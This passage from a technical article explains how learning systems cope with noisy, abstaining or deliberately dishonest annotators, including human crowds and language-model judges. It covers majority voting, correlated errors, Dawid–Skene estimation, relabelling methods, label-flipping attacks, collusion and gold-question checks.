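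Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Yan and Zhang cite a proof that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm with a practical running time can do noticeably better than guessing on some data that a flat boundary classifies with hardly any errors. More favorable assumptions help only to a degree. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) summarizes what is known about passive learning with bounded noise and inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the boundary passes through the origin, the running time grows polynomially with the number of features and 1/ε. If the boundary may lie anywhere, the best known running time grows like the number of features raised to a power of about log(1/ε), and there is evidence that this is necessary.

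In the agnostic setting, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives an algorithm with a practical running time, but its error can be several times that of the best classifier in the class. If it were three times, a best-in-class error of 10% could become 30%. The learner also has to invent examples for the expert to label, an approach that failed when Lang and Baum tried it with handwritten characters.

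## Asking again, asking several people, or asking about something new

The learner can check an expert's answer by asking her again, asking other people, or comparing it with the answers for similar examples. But each check uses labels that could have gone to new examples, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the classifier more than those examples would.

### Majority votes

The simplest remedy is to ask an odd number of annotators and keep the commonest answer. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the arithmetic for two categories. If every annotator is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a vote among 2N + 1 of them is right with probability

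q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1 − p)^i.

Here i is the number of wrong answers, the sum runs from i = 0 to N, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 2N + 1 annotators answer wrongly.

If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, because all three err on 0.8% of examples and exactly two err on 9.6%. A vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time, and a vote of seven 3.3%. Going from one annotator to three removes 9.6 percentage points of error, but going from three to five removes only 4.6. If annotators are right less than half the time, each extra pair makes the result worse.

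Voting can also be less accurate than asking the best annotator alone. If three people have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, their majority vote is right 90.2% of the time, barely more often than the best of them. If their accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the vote is right 91% of the time, so asking only the best annotator would be more accurate and cheaper, provided that somebody knows who that is.

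### What the same labels could buy

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers a team with a budget of 12,000 annotations, which can label 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 20%, the first dataset has 2,400 wrong labels and the second about 416.

The larger dataset is still probably the better one. Under bounded noise, the number of labels a good learner needs grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so a label with error rate η is worth about (1 − 2η)² of a correct one. At a 20% error rate that is 0.36, so the 12,000 single labels are worth about 4,320 correct ones. At 10.4% it is 0.63, so the 4,000 majority votes are worth about 2,510. By this measure, a three-way vote never makes an example more than 2.25 times as valuable, but it takes three times as many labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also concludes that when examples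 are cheap and workers are good enough, it is better to label many examples once than a few several times.

The calculation assumes that unlabelled examples are free, but Sheng and colleagues point out that they often aren't. To teach a program whether two web pages describe the same product, somebody must first extract the relevant details from both pages, which can cost more than the label. Labelling an existing example again avoids this preparation cost. At a 20% error rate, buying three labels per example becomes the better choice once preparing an example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label.

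Sheng and colleagues also found that repeating labels sometimes helps more than labeling new examples, even when the new examples are free. They trained decision trees on 12 datasets, with simulated errors that were equally likely for every example. The calculation above can't produce this result because it assumes a learner that averages out errors about as well as possible, whereas a decision tree may fit some of the wrong labels. New examples also help less as the learner acquires more of them, so cleaner labels may eventually help more.

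A limited pool of examples also changes the comparison between repeat and new labels. *ActiveLab* (2023) compares a learner that can request either kind with one that labels only new examples. Both started with 500 labelled examples and a pool of 1,500, and requested 100 labels at a time from simulated annotators. The difference in accuracy grew as the annotators made more mistakes. For object detection, where people draw boxes around things in pictures, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeat labels from human annotators were worth collecting only if the training method made use of the disagreement between annotators. Otherwise, they slightly reduced performance.

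Sheng and colleagues propose keeping that disagreement by training on weighted copies of an example, one for each answer it received, instead of using a single majority label. The learner can then tell a split vote from a unanimous one. They also found that choosing which examples get extra labels is generally better than repeating every question equally often. For instance, an example with two conflicting labels is a better candidate for another label than one with a dozen identical ones.

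### Repeating the questions of a search

Repetition is more valuable in an active search than the comparison of datasets suggests, because a single label can decide where all the later queries go. Suppose that bisection asks ten questions and each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The probability that all ten are right is only 11%. Majority votes raise it:

| Replies per question | Labels in total | Chance that all ten answers are right |
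|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% |
| 3 | 30 | 33% |
| 5 | 50 | 55% |
| 15 | 150 | 96% |

Even 150 labels is far fewer than the roughly 1,000 a passive learner needs with a perfect expert. The active learner could use fewer still by repeating early questions more often than late ones, since an early mistake usually does more damage.

The table's figures are too optimistic for the last few questions, because those concern inputs close to the threshold, where people are often nearly evenly divided. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) measures an item's difficulty by θ, the share of the crowd that would label it positive. Its example is judging from a photograph whether somebody is an adult. For a 40-year-old, θ is close to 1 and three votes are plenty. For a 17-year-old, θ might be 0.45, and it would take about 270 votes to be 95% sure of getting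 the crowd's majority opinion. A rule that keeps asking until the vote is decisive would use most of its budget on photographs of teenagers. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses a parameter that stops very difficult examples from exhausting the budget.

### When voters share their mistakes

Asking the doctor with the outdated cut-off the same question again doesn't correct the error, and asking 15 doctors doesn't help either if they all trained under the same guideline.

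A vote's accuracy is limited even when annotators share only some of their mistakes. Suppose every annotator is wrong about the same 10% of examples and makes independent mistakes on 11.1% of the others. Each annotator's error rate is then 20%, as before.

| Voters | Vote wrong, independent errors | Vote wrong, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
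| No limit | 0% | 10% |

With three voters, the problem is hard to notice because the vote still removes a third of the errors. Adding more voters removes almost no further errors.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' correctness, the share of right votes has variance

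p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. The N voters are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can't exceed 1/ρ. In the table's second case ρ is 0.44, so a panel of these annotators of any size is equivalent to at most 2.25 independent voters.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A vote gives every annotator equal weight. To give good annotators more weight, a team needs to know how accurate each one is. It can test them on examples with known answers, but somebody must first supply those answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene devised a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy using only the pattern of agreement between annotators.

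In their model every example has a hidden true label. Every annotator j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry cⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the truth is k. If πₖ is the share of examples in category k, and annotator j answered lⱼ, then

P(true label is k) is proportional to πₖ × c₁(k, l₁) × c₂(k, l₂) × ...

The true labels would be easy to estimate if the matrices were known, and vice versa. Expectation–maximisation, a general method for such problems, alternates between estimating the two. It usually starts by estimating the matrices from the majority votes. It then uses the matrices to compute a probability for every label, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

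Suppose that doctors A, B and C each label 20 scans. The majority calls ten positive and ten negative. In each group of ten, all three doctors agree on five scans, A alone dissents on one, B alone on two, and C alone on two. Measured against the majority, A is right 90% of the time and B and C 80%, for positive and negative scans alike. Half the scans are positive, so πₖ cancels out. For the scans that the majority called positive, the first round gives:

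| Answers of A, B, C | If the scan is positive | If it is negative | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 99% |
| −, +, + | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 | 64% |
| +, −, + | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 90% |
| +, +, − | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 90% |

The method now re-estimates the matrices, counting the scan in the second row as 64% positive and 36% negative. The accuracy of B and C falls to 76%, because they no longer get full credit for outvoting A, while A's stays at about 89%. The probability that the disputed scan is positive then drops to 55%. It falls below one half in the fourth round and settles at 28%, with A's accuracy at 95% and B's and C's at 72%. The method therefore accepts A's label over the one B and C gave, because those two doctors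 disagree with each other so often that their agreement on this scan is weak evidence.

Twenty scans are far too few for reliable estimates, and the method needs annotators to label many of the same examples. Sheng and colleagues describe Dawid and Skene's version as having every annotator label every example, which is seldom possible with a small label budget.

The model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If B and C both use the outdated cut-off of 0.55, they always agree with each other, and A, who correctly uses 0.30, disagrees with them on the 25% of patients who fall between the two cut-offs. Measured against the majority, A therefore appears to be right only 75% of the time, while B and C appear perfect. After the first round, the method treats every majority label as certain, so later rounds change nothing and it ranks A, the only correct doctor,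 last. Annotators who collude can exploit the same weakness.

### Cheap and expensive annotators

Suppose a nurse charges 1 per label and is wrong 20% of the time, while a specialist charges 10 and is wrong 2% of the time. If the nurses' errors are independent, a majority vote of nine nurses is also wrong 2% of the time and costs 9. If the nurses share mistakes on 10% of patients, as in the earlier table, no number of them can match the specialist. So the best choice of annotator can depend more on how errors overlap than on how many each person makes.

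A team can also divide the work. Take the pool from the earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 cases are hard, and a nurse mislabels 30% of those and 5% of the rest:

| Who labels | Price | Wrong labels, independent errors | Wrong labels, nurses all share their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse for everything | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Three nurses for everything | 3,000 | 49 | 100 |
| Specialist for the 200 hard cases, one nurse for the rest | 2,800 | 44 | 44 |

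The last plan requires somebody to know which cases are hard for nurses. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) studied this problem with a learner that trains a second classifier to predict where a cheap annotator and an expert would disagree, and consults the expert there. Shafir and colleagues note that this work assumes the expert is always right. Forhad and Shi object in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) that extra annotators are impractical in fields with few experts, where it is also hard to tell how much weight each opinion deserves.

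The cheapest option is for the learner to label some examples itself. *SoCal* (Kiyasseh, Clifton and Zhu, 2020) does this with recordings of heart activity. It trains an extra network to predict when its classifier will be wrong, then compares the network's scores for labelled recordings that the classifier gets right with its scores for those it gets wrong. Until the two sets of scores are clearly different, the system sends every query to a physician. After that, it sends only the recordings whose scores look like those of past mistakes, and labels the others with its own predictions.

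Kiyasseh and colleagues report that this reduces the physicians' work while keeping performance strong, even when the expert makes errors. But the extra network learns what counts as a mistake from the expert's labels, so if the expert is consistently wrong about some type of recording, a classifier that classifies those recordings correctly will appear to need her help.

### Experts who decline to answer

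An expert who may answer "I don't know" effectively decides which questions should go to someone else. The learner can also use her refusals to locate the decision boundary, as the algorithm of Yan and colleagues does.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the expert declines to label x with probability 1 − √|x − 0.30|, so she always declines at the threshold. The learner repeatedly asks about the points that divide its current interval into quarters, which are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at the start. She declines 78%, 55% and 33% of the time. Since she declines more at 0.5 than at 0.75, the threshold must be closer to 0.5, and the learner discards everything above 0.75. It then asks about 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.5625. She declines 66%, 73% and 49% of the time, so the learner discards everything above 0.5625.

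Each step removes a quarter of the interval. The algorithm also compares the positive and negative labels the expert does give, and acts on whichever comparison becomes statistically significant first. It needs no advance knowledge of how often she errs or declines to answer.

Yan and colleagues compare two experts to show why a refusal is better than a guess. The first always answers, but at distance Δ from the threshold she is wrong with probability ½(1 − Δ^γ), where γ is a positive constant. This is the error rate she would have if she knew the answer with probability Δ^γ and otherwise tossed a coin. The second is never wrong but declines to answer with probability 1 − Δ^γ, which is how often the first would toss a coin. To find the threshold to within ε, the learner needs on the order of ε^(−2γ) queries with the first expert and ε^(−γ) with the second, ignoring logarithms. With γ = 1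 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 queries with the first and 100 with the second.

Refusals don't help locate the boundary if the expert refuses at the same rate all around it. In another example from Yan and colleagues, the expert refuses 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so the learner has to rely on the expert's labels again to find a threshold inside that range.

Refusals also show only where the expert is unsure, which may not be where the true boundary lies. The doctor with the outdated cut-off would be hesitant around 0.55 and confident at 0.30, so her refusals would only help the learner find the outdated cut-off faster. The algorithm also needs to estimate how often she refuses a single input, which is impossible if she always gives that input the same response.

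### Methods that look for suspect labels

Researchers have recently proposed several methods for finding and handling wrong labels. In Noise-Aware Active Sampling, Shafir and colleagues replace a suspect label with new ones from the same neighbourhood. Forhad and Shi ask the same annotator the same question again.

Noise-Aware Active Sampling alternates between choosing a small batch of queries and filtering the labels acquired so far. One of its filters splits the labelled examples into several parts, trains a simple model on all but one part at a time, and rejects a label if fewer than half the models agree with it. The query strategy then treats the rejected example's neighbourhood as unlabelled and may choose another example from it.

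This could make the learner keep querying regions where every example is hard to label. A second version therefore reduces the weight of a rejected example's neighbourhood by the estimated noise rate. If the filter rejects 40% of all labels, for instance, the neighbourhood keeps 60% of its weight. On the human labels of CIFAR100N, this version did slightly better than both the original version and the unmodified coverage strategy.

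Shafir and colleagues give two reasons for not returning a suspect example to the annotator. The pool contains plenty of similar examples, and the same person is likely to repeat the mistake. They allow that relabelling may be worthwhile with several annotators, or when there is good reason to think the annotator would change her mind.

Forhad and Shi instead reserve part of the budget for repeat queries. Their method ranks existing labels by two signs of error, closeness to the current decision boundary and conflict with the labels of similar examples. The ranking initially gives most weight to closeness to the boundary, then gradually shifts towards conflict with similar examples. The method may relabel the same example up to three times.

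They argue that asking one annotator again is mathematically equivalent to asking a group of annotators with the same average error rate. That is true of a single reply, but a second reply adds information only if its error is independent of the first. They acknowledge that real errors may be correlated and treat independence as a first approximation. Their simulated annotator makes independent errors, so relabelling corrected 39% of the wrong labels in one test. It would have corrected none if the annotator had repeated the same errors.

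Even when the annotator's errors are independent each time, the benefit of relabelling depends on choosing labels that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the annotator is wrong 30% of the time and each new reply replaces the old one. If the learner picks 100 labels at random, about 30 are wrong. Relabelling corrects about 21 of those but spoils about 21 of the 70 that were right, so nothing improves. If the learner instead picks 100 labels of which 60 are wrong, relabelling corrects about 42 and spoils about 12, a net gain of 30 correct labels.

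The published tests differ so much that their results can't rank the methods:

| Method | Errors tested | Budget | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-Aware Active Sampling (Shafir and colleagues) | Simulated, up to 80%; human, 40.2% | A few correct labels expected per category | The same coverage strategies without the method | Better in most simulated tests; slightly better on human labels |
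| Deep Active Re-Labeling (Forhad and Shi) | Simulated, 10% to 50%, plus confusions between similar digits | 100 to 1,000 starting labels, then new and repeat queries | No relabelling, random relabelling and two other ways of choosing labels to check | On handwritten digits with 30% noise, 95% accuracy against 91% for ActiveLab |
| NCAL-R (Goel and colleagues) | Simulated, according to the paper, but without reported figures | 10% to 40% of 130,000 images | Random selection and two diversity strategies | Higher accuracy with the original labels |

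When the simulated annotator confused similar digits, such as 1 and 7, Forhad and Shi's method reached 84.9% accuracy after 50 rounds and ActiveLab reached 83.7%, though ActiveLab was ahead at rounds 25 and 35. Accuracy without relabelling was 70.1%, so the decision to relabel mattered much more than the choice between these two methods. Accuracy with random relabelling fell from 77.3% to 74.2% over the last 15 rounds, so differences of a few points may be chance.

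NCAL-R has the weakest evidence on label errors, since Goel and colleagues claim that it copes better with simulated errors but give no figures. It gives each unlabelled image two scores. The first measures how much the image would shift the category averages relative to one another in the network's internal representation. The second counts how often the predicted label changes late in training. Neither score measures whether an acquired label is right, and the category averages depend on those labels. The second score also favours images whose predicted label keeps changing, which may well be the ones that annotators find hard.

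Medical researchers often have datasets in which every example already has a label, but experts have time to check only some of them. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) ranks examples by estimates of how likely the current label is to be correct and how difficult the example is to label. Difficulty matters because one expert can usually correct a mistake on a clear image, while an ambiguous image may need several experts, who may still disagree. In experiments on ordinary photographs and a medical imaging benchmark, cleaning reduced the harm that wrong labels do to training and to evaluation, where they can give a better classifier a lower score.

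In *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos*, many of the errors arose because the researchers applied each video's labels to all its frames, including frames in which the tool wasn't visible. Some of the video labels were also already wrong. Repeating this process would have reproduced the same errors, so the researchers needed a different source of labels. They used a group of models to find the 24,997 frames where the predictions differed most from the labels, and people corrected those labels by hand.

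### Language models as annotators

Large language models can label text for much less than people charge, which makes voting look attractive again. *Active learning with label quality control* reports that two to five people had to label every ImageNet picture, which added one to four times the price of a single label. With language models, even a panel of ten can be affordable, but it is useful only if its members make different mistakes.

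*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made the same errors on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the confusions on those items, the models saw a contradiction where there was none. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged pairs of answers had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.51 independent judges. By the formula for correlated votes, adding more models of the same kind could never make the first panel worth more than 2.6 independent voters, or the second more than 4.9.

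Using different models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.24 across different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found more overlap between accurate models, so a team that replaces its weaker models with better ones may end up with a less independent panel.

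A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Unequal skill alone probably can't explain this, because 15 independent voters who were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95%. When these models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which one.

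There is some evidence in favour of voting. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement between language models and human coders using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Replacing individual models with their majority vote raised agreement with individual humans by 0.07 on average, and replacing individual humans with their majority vote raised agreement with the models by 0.08. So language models, like people, make some individual errors that a vote can remove. The result is less informative about shared errors, because models and people will also agree when they make the same mistake.

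Another approach is to ask one model the same question in different words. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, often changed its answer when the wording changed. Voting over five wordings raised a consistency score from 0.71 to nearly 0.9, and ten wordings raised it to 0.95. The paper warns that more consistent labels aren't necessarily more correct. For example, the doctor with the outdated cut-off would have scored 1 for consistency despite applying the wrong criterion.

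A team could also use language models as the cheap annotators and pay a person to settle their disagreements. Shared errors limit this plan too, because the models may all agree on a wrong label, and the person would then never see the item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so they were wrong on about 15% of these 341 items. To find wrong labels that the models agree on, the team would also have to pay for human labels on a random sample of the unanimous answers.

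## Annotators who answer falsely on purpose

Several language models may give the same wrong answer by accident. People can do it by agreement, and an annotator acting alone may also have a reason to lie. The reason matters because it affects which labels are wrong and which checks can find them. Pei and Yue (2022) separate irresponsible crowd workers, who are careless or lack the necessary skills, from malicious ones, who give wrong answers on purpose. Dividing both groups by motive gives four types:

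- A careless annotator tries to answer correctly but slips.
- An annotator who saves effort does less work than the question needs. In *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help*, people drew boxes around objects in pictures, and their accuracy fell as the pictures required more work.
- An annotator with a stake wants certain examples to get a certain wrong label. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, give the example of a shared spam filter that learns from its users' reports, which lets an attacker with an account mislabel his own mail.
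- A coordinated group agrees on its false answers in advance. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, mention students who grade one another's work and collude to inflate the marks.

An annotator who always lies is fairly harmless. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) splits a worker's accuracy into skill and intention. With two categories, a skilled annotator who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, because a learner that knows the error rate can reverse the answers. An annotator who wants to do damage therefore has to tell the truth often enough that the learner doesn't reverse his answers.

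### Lies aimed at the labels that matter

Suppose the true threshold is 0.30, and the annotator wants the classifier to use 0.40 so that it labels everyone in between as healthy. If the learner uses bisection, he only has to answer as though the threshold were 0.40. He first tells the truth about 0.5 and 0.25, then lies about 0.375. After ten answers, four of them lies, the search has settled on 0.40 and the classifier mislabels 10% of inputs. If he had lied only about 0.375, the error would have been 7.5%.

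To move the threshold just as far for a passive learner with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen points, the annotator would have to falsify just over half of the 100 or so labels between 0.30 and 0.40. That is about 50 false labels, or 5% of the total. Random errors at the same rate would hardly move the threshold.

The queries also help the liar choose which answers to falsify. After questions about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, he can work out which interval the learner is searching and what his next answer will rule out. Uncertainty sampling is less predictable than bisection, but it still gives him examples near the current boundary. An annotator who gets random examples learns nothing about the model from them. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies an adversary who corrupts a pool with a particular target in mind, and finds that active learning can use many fewer labels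 than passive learning only if the corrupted share is small.

### Label flipping

The early experiments on deliberate mislabelling used support vector machines, classifiers that separate two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) made a preliminary study of how well these classifiers withstand an adversary who flips labels. They searched for the set of flips that would tilt the boundary furthest.

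Xiao and colleagues later compared four attacks, an improved version of this one and three others, with simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip. They tested them on five public datasets, using 500 training examples from each. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the four attacks raised the error rate to almost 50%, which is no better than guessing. Flipping the same number of labels at random, or those nearest to or farthest from the boundary, barely raised it to 30%. On artificial data with a curved boundary, 20 flips among 200 labels raised the error rate from 2.5% to 21.75%.

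These attackers knew the learning algorithm and the whole training set, and could flip any label. An annotator usually sees only the examples he labels, so he would probably do less damage with the same number of false labels.

Flipping the labels nearest to the boundary was one of the weaker attacks, while flipping the farthest labels worked rather well against linear support vector machines. Uncertainty sampling therefore doesn't automatically give a dishonest annotator the most damaging labels to falsify. He benefits more from the small number of labels and from the influence each has on the next query. However, Xiao and colleagues suggest reversing their calculation to find the labels with the most influence on training, so that an active learner can request them. A learner that did this would let a dishonest annotator falsify the most influential labels.

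### Three colluders out of five

Suppose five annotators, A to E, label the same 100 product reviews as fake or genuine. A and B are honest and always right. C, D and E have taken money from a seller to label 20 of his fake reviews as genuine, and they label the other 80 correctly.

| Annotators | Correct labels | Agreement with the majority | Average agreement with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
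| A and B (honest) | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| C, D and E (colluding) | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The majority is wrong about all 20 reviews, and both measures of agreement rank A and B last. Dawid and Skene's method would also treat C, D and E as perfect. If A and B sometimes made mistakes, they would look even worse, because they would occasionally disagree with each other while the colluders could copy one another's answers.

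A better measure of agreement wouldn't help. If the 20 reviews were genuine, C, D and E were honest, and a rival seller had paid A and B to call the reviews fake, all five people would give the same answers as before. A method that uses only the answers must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them. It can assume that most annotators are honest, but that assumption is false in the original case.

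If the requester (the person or company paying for the labels) knows that one of the two groups is honest, a trusted answer about a single disputed review is enough to show which one. If the requester instead checks five reviews at random, there is a 32% chance that none of them is among the 20 disputed reviews, and then all five annotators pass. Evidence could also come from outside the labels, such as a purchase record, or payment details showing that three accounts belong to one person.

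Liars who don't coordinate are much easier to deal with. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) points out that adversaries who all act independently are just like ordinary workers with little skill. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that can in principle handle a dishonest majority, but it requires more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of categories, so at least five for two categories and 101 for ten. The honest annotators must also have different patterns of error, and the adversaries must not base their answers on the honest annotators' answers.

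### Learning from a partly reliable crowd

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) proves what a learner can achieve if some annotators in a large pool are perfect and the others answer however they like. It assumes that one of the classifiers the learner can output is always right.

If about 70% of the annotators are perfect, the learner could simply take a majority vote on every example. But the votes needed per example grow with the logarithm of the size of the dataset, because a learner that expects perfect labels can't tolerate even a few wrong ones. Awasthi and colleagues need fewer votes because they train three rough classifiers and combine them:

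1. The learner takes majority votes on a small random sample and trains the first classifier on them.
2. It then looks for the first classifier's mistakes. For each new example it asks one annotator at a time, and drops the example once most of the answers agree with the classifier. It takes further votes on the examples that remain, and trains the second classifier on a mixture in which half of the examples are the first one's mistakes.
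3. It trains the third classifier on examples where the first two disagree.

The final classifier takes a majority vote of the three classifiers. If each is wrong on 5% of examples like those it was trained on, the final error is at most 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Searching for the first classifier's mistakes needs few answers because an example it gets right takes only about 2.5 on average. For a small enough permitted error, the total number of labels is within a constant factor of what a perfect expert would have to supply. No annotator has to label more than one example, and the learner needs no trusted answers.

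If perfect annotators make up a smaller share α, possibly below one half, the learner also needs a few answers from a trusted expert. When the annotators are clearly divided on an example, the learner asks the expert, permanently drops everyone who got that example wrong, and starts again. With the five annotators, this would remove C, D and E at once. Annotators who lie about different examples take longer to remove, because each trusted answer exposes only some of them. The algorithm needs at most 2/α trusted answers, which is 20 if a tenth of the annotators are perfect. Awasthi and colleagues say that one is enough if α is close to one half, such as 0.4.

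The conditions are demanding, since perfect annotators must never make a mistake. The model also treats each annotator as a fixed rule that gives every input a label, so it doesn't cover someone who answers a test question honestly and then starts lying.

Awasthi and colleagues show that good annotators can be identified even when none are perfect, as long as most are good. Good annotators must have an error rate of at most ε, and all others at least 4ε. If ε is 2%, two good annotators disagree on at most 4% of examples, while a good one and a bad one disagree on at least 6%, so comparing pairs separates the groups. But the theorem assumes that no annotator has an error rate between 2% and 8%, so it doesn't cover one who lies about a carefully chosen 5% of examples. Even once the good annotators are known, learning an accurate classifier from them is as hard as learning in the agnostic setting.

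Steinhardt and colleagues study a different task, in which raters score items and a manager wants to find the top fraction β of them. A fraction α of the raters are reliable. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Because the reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, they form a large cluster, and at most 1/α clusters can be that large. The manager rates a few items and uses those ratings to choose between the clusters.

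Any two raters will have scored few of the same items, so the algorithm first has to estimate the missing scores. It also gives each rater the same number of top places, so a spammer who rates half the items as excellent gains no extra influence.

The reliable raters can make errors, but those errors must be independent. To choose items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible selection, each rater must score about 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager about 1/(βε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Neither number grows with the size of the collection. With β = 0.5, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the formulas give 50 ratings for the manager and 10,000 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think the figure for raters can probably be lowered. For now, the theorem mainly shows that a small amount of trusted work can be enough even when most raters are dishonest.

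If reliable raters are in the minority, the manager's own ratings are necessary. Without them, colluders could imitate the reliable raters exactly but with the items shuffled, and no one could tell from the scores which group was reliable.

### Active learning with lying experts

Experiments on active learning have produced more optimistic results. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles*, model the experts and the data together. They report that when only a third of the experts were genuine, their learner did as well as one that always receives correct labels. It also beat majority voting and an established method for weighting annotators, even when every expert was weak or malicious.

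The argument about the two sellers limits how far this can generalise. If all the experts agreed on the same plausible false rule, no learner could discover the true one from their answers. The method must therefore benefit from something else, such as correct labels collected before the queries began, or liars who don't coordinate well.

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, keep a trusted set of labelled examples secret from the annotators and test the classifier on it after each round of queries. If accuracy falls by more than a preset amount, three other annotators relabel the new examples. The method discards any example with conflicting labels and reduces the trust placed in an annotator whom the other three unanimously contradict.

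Lin and colleagues tested this on pictures of airplanes and frogs with eleven simulated annotators. Ten were honest but wrong 5% of the time, and one labeled airplanes as frogs. The new method reached 89% accuracy, while a learner that selected pictures at random stayed at about 50%. It is hard to see how one dishonest annotator could keep accuracy that low, since it would have falsified only about 4.5% of the labels if the annotators shared the work equally and half the pictures were airplanes. The new method also chose more varied pictures and trained on extra artificial ones, and it needed only about half as many labels even when all the annotators were honest. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking the annotators.

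A secret test set can also miss a lie about one rare type of example, because such a lie may barely change overall accuracy. And someone has to be sure the set is clean. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes detection as harder when the training data may have been corrupt from the start and no part of it is known to be safe.

### Gold questions

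Requesters usually check annotators by including gold questions, whose answers they already know. These work well against people who guess. In the experiment with boxes around objects, visible gold questions, which give workers feedback on their accuracy as they go, were the only standard quality measure that improved the results.

Gold questions are much less effective against an annotator who lies rarely. If he lies about 20 of 1,000 examples and answers the rest correctly, and 20 random examples are gold questions, there is only a 33% chance that he gets at least one of them wrong. An honest annotator with a 5% error rate has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong, so she is more likely to look suspicious.

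Annotators may also recognise the gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that colluding workers can identify these questions by sharing information, because a requester has only a limited supply of them. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the questions flagged as gold but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. Workers who intended to sabotage the task would presumably have behaved differently.

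Active learning makes test questions easier for annotators to recognize. If a search has narrowed to the interval between 0.375 and 0.5, a question about 0.9 is obviously a test. The requester can avoid this by having a trusted expert answer some of the learner's real queries afterwards, starting with those on which annotators disagree. This takes expert time, and it doesn't work for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as translating a paragraph.

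### Reputation

A requester can also give more weight to annotators with a good record, but if the record measures agreement with the majority, this may strengthen a colluding group. In the review example, a rule that dismisses anyone below 90% agreement would remove A and B, leaving no one to contradict the colluders.

A simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) used 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool, a vote weighted by reliability was less accurate than a simple majority vote. Two methods based on probability models stayed accurate up to about 35% saboteurs, but their results varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs grew.

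A record based on trusted answers is safer, but an annotator can still earn a good record with honest work and then lie when lying benefits them. Reputation is also least useful at the start of a search, when false answers do the most damage and no annotator has a record yet.

### Paying for the truth

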